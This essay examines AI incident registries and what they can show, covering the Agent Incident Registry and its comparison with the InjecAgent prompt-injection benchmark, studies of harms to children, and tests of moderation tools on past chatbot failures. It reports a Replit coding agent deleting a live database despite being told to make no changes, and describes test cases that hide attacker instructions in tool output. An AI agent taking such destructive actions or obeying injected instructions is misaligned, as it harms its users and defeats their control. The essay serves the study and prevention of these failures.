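A company can also use records to decide what to test. *The Agent Incident Registry*, which covers AI agents, was built for this purpose. It searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and academic demonstrations, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. It froze this set on September 5, 2026, so that others could reproduce its analysis while the live registry continued to grow.

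Each record needs a working link and an exact quotation that supports it. The creators set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a source. One person assigned or settled the labels and a second checked all of them. The second could see the first's labels, so there is no independent measure of agreement.

The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The registry counts this as real harm. It counts EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer.

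| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed to or by a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** | **184** |

The creators compared these records with InjecAgent, a *benchmark* (a standard set of tests) for AI agents. It combines 17 tools that an agent might use with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases, each with an attacker's instruction hidden in the text that a tool returns to the agent. The creators matched the tools to the registry's twelve kinds of system and found that the cases covered only three: workplace assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186).

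The registry has 92 records of failures that involved no attacker, and InjecAgent has no test cases of this kind. A company that tested its coding agent only with InjecAgent could learn whether the agent follows hidden instructions, but not whether it might delete a database on its own.

This comparison is a good example of how a registry can expose a gap in a set of tests. It doesn't show that agent testing as a whole has the same gap, because it covers only one benchmark, which was designed to test how agents handle hidden instructions. Another benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 ordinary tasks as well as 629 attacks. The registry's creators disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so the employer has a commercial interest in finding such gaps.

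### What the registry can't support

The paper rules out using its data to rank vendors, estimate how common failures are, draw causal conclusions about autonomy or safeguards, or automate decisions about severity.

The reasons are clearest in its figures on autonomy. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about simple assistants. This difference could come mostly from what researchers chose to study, rather than from autonomy making agents more dangerous. Disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm, accounted for 76 of the 83 records about assistants but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems.

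A single website can also change the results. Of these 336 records, 81 (24%) involved real harm. One security researcher's site supplied 75 of the records, none involving real harm, and without them the share rises to 31%. Similarly, vendors that disclose more flaws would look worse in a ranking.

Of the 487 records, 390 have no information about whether a safeguard worked, which is the most important gap for prevention. Developers can learn from the records what to test, but seldom how to prevent the failures.

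### Benchmarks and harm to children

Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 incidents involving children and argue that tests of AI models miss most of what goes wrong in use. They assigned each incident one primary failure, the one most directly connected with the harm.

| Primary failure | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation or oversight | 779 | 59% | Use that breaks the norms of its setting (398) |
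| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

After a pilot, two people labelled the incidents independently and then resolved their differences. In a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 for kinds of harm, 0.67 for failures, and 0.58 for whether a report described a plausible but unconfirmed worst case. Firm conclusions about harms and failures conventionally require agreement above 0.80, so the paper calls its findings on failures provisional. The labellers disagreed most about boundaries within the table's groups, such as malicious versus merely improper use, so the broad totals are probably more reliable than the finer categories.

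Model tests can miss problems in how a system is used. For example, a weapons detector at a school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A test could have measured how often the detector raised false alarms, but it couldn't have revealed that the school had no step for a person to confirm an alarm before armed police responded.

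However, Jiao and colleagues didn't run any benchmarks or look up how the systems in their collection had scored. They inferred the claim in their title, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, from the failure labels. Tests can also catch some deployment failures. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues treat this mainly as a failure of context, but the *Washington Post*, which they cite, found the problem by testing the chatbot. The study makes a good case for tests that imitate how children use a product, but it can't show how many of the 1,331 incidents better tests would have caught.

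### Testing safeguards on past failures

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from AIID and other sources and kept 68 harmful chatbot conversations whose exact wording was fully or mostly public. They wrote a corrected version of each, in which the chatbot behaved well, and tested ten moderation systems, which are meant to detect harmful content, on both sets.

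OpenAI's moderation tool caught 8 of the 68 harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Microsoft's Azure tool caught 33 with one false alarm. LLM Guard caught 52, the most of the ten tools, but also flagged 35 corrected conversations. More than a third of the incidents involved false or invented information, which a content filter can't detect without access to the facts.

General-purpose language models did better when the researchers gave them a list of hazards to look for. GPT-4o caught 61 with five false alarms. But the researchers had based the list on the same incidents, so it might work less well on new ones. The models and tools also date from early 2025 or before, so current ones could score differently. The method is still useful because a company can replay the conversations through its own safeguards without waiting for its customers to encounter the same failures.

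### Repairs, recalls and rules

Most companies don't appear to change much after a public failure. Le Jeune and colleagues found no operational change in 69% of their cases, a patch in 19% and a complete shutdown in 12%. These figures come from public information, so some companies may have made repairs without announcing them.

The figures also concern companies whose own systems had failed. Those companies heard about the failures from journalists and angry customers, so they didn't need a registry to learn of them. A registry helps prevent failures only if a different company reads the record and acts on it.

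Nobody has published a verifiable example of a registry record leading a company to repair or recall a system, or a government to write a rule. Companies may well have made such changes privately.

The registries have had some influence on the debate about reporting rules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used a count of more than 10,000 incidents reported in the news since 2014 to argue that the UK needs an official reporting system. Paeth and colleagues say they have advised companies and governments that wanted to set up incident databases. Official bodies also use the data, as the OECD does in its analysis of media trends. These uses could eventually make AI safer, but only if the resulting reports lead somebody to change a system.

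The Federation of American Scientists, which proposes a US government reporting hub, considers the existing databases more useful for holding developers publicly accountable than for government analysis. The evidence supports this view better than the claim that the databases prevent repeated failures.

### The argument over repetition

The case for the registries is that they cost little to run and keep a public record of AI incidents that nobody else keeps. AIID lists two incident editors, and AIAAIC relies partly on volunteers. Developers see mainly their own failures, and most reports to governments stay confidential. If the registries prevented even one serious injury a year, they would probably be worth what they cost.

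Supporters also point to aviation, where incident databases have supported safety procedures and regulators' decisions, according to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025). But according to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, safety measures in transport draw on investigators' findings about root causes. AI registries mostly lack such findings. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer doubts that broad incident reporting would be very useful and would rather focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

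The objection about missing causes is stronger for some failures than for others. An engineer who reads that a chatbot invented a crime learns almost nothing about how to prevent such errors. But a head teacher who reads about the bag of chips can require a person to check each alarm, without knowing why the detector failed. The records are probably most useful to organisations that deploy AI, because many of the remedies available to them are procedural.

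Critics can also point out that known failures keep happening. Meta's BlenderBot falsely called a Dutch politician a terrorist, and ChatGPT later falsely claimed that a mayor had been in prison for bribery. Within months of the Replit incident, people were posting about other agents that had destroyed users' files. These repeats show that recording a failure isn't enough to prevent it, but they don't rule out that the records helped. Developers already knew that chatbots invent facts and didn't know how to stop them completely, so better records wouldn't have solved the problem. AI use also grew quickly, and there might have been even more repeats without the records.

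Defenders reply that prevented incidents aren't recorded. If a product manager reads about the YouTube Kids incident and drops a risky feature, no journalist will report the harm that didn't happen. They are right, so the lack of documented successes isn't strong evidence against the registries. It isn't evidence for them either, because there would also be no documented successes if nobody had learned anything.

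### A study that could test it

A randomised trial could tell these possibilities apart. Trustible already matches incidents to its customers' products, so it could turn on the alerts for a random half of the companies that agreed to take part. The other half would get general advice about AI harms for the same products, then the alerts after the trial ended. This would isolate the effect of the incident records, which the Farsight study couldn't do.

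Independent testers could try to reproduce known failures in every product before its launch, without knowing which companies had received alerts. For the medicine chatbot, they would ask the kind of question that led to the harm in example B. The researchers shouldn't rely on counts of later incidents, because serious ones are rare and many never become public.

Suppose 30% of products without alerts repeated a failure that was already on record, and alerts reduced this to 20%. The trial would need about 290 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if many came from the same companies. Trustible might not have enough suitable customers, but several vendors could run the trial together.

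The researchers should also record who opened each alert, whether they thought it applied to their product, and what they changed. If the alerts made no difference, these details would show where the process had failed. Teams that never opened the alerts would need a better way to receive records, while teams that read them and still couldn't fix the problem would need records with more information about causes.
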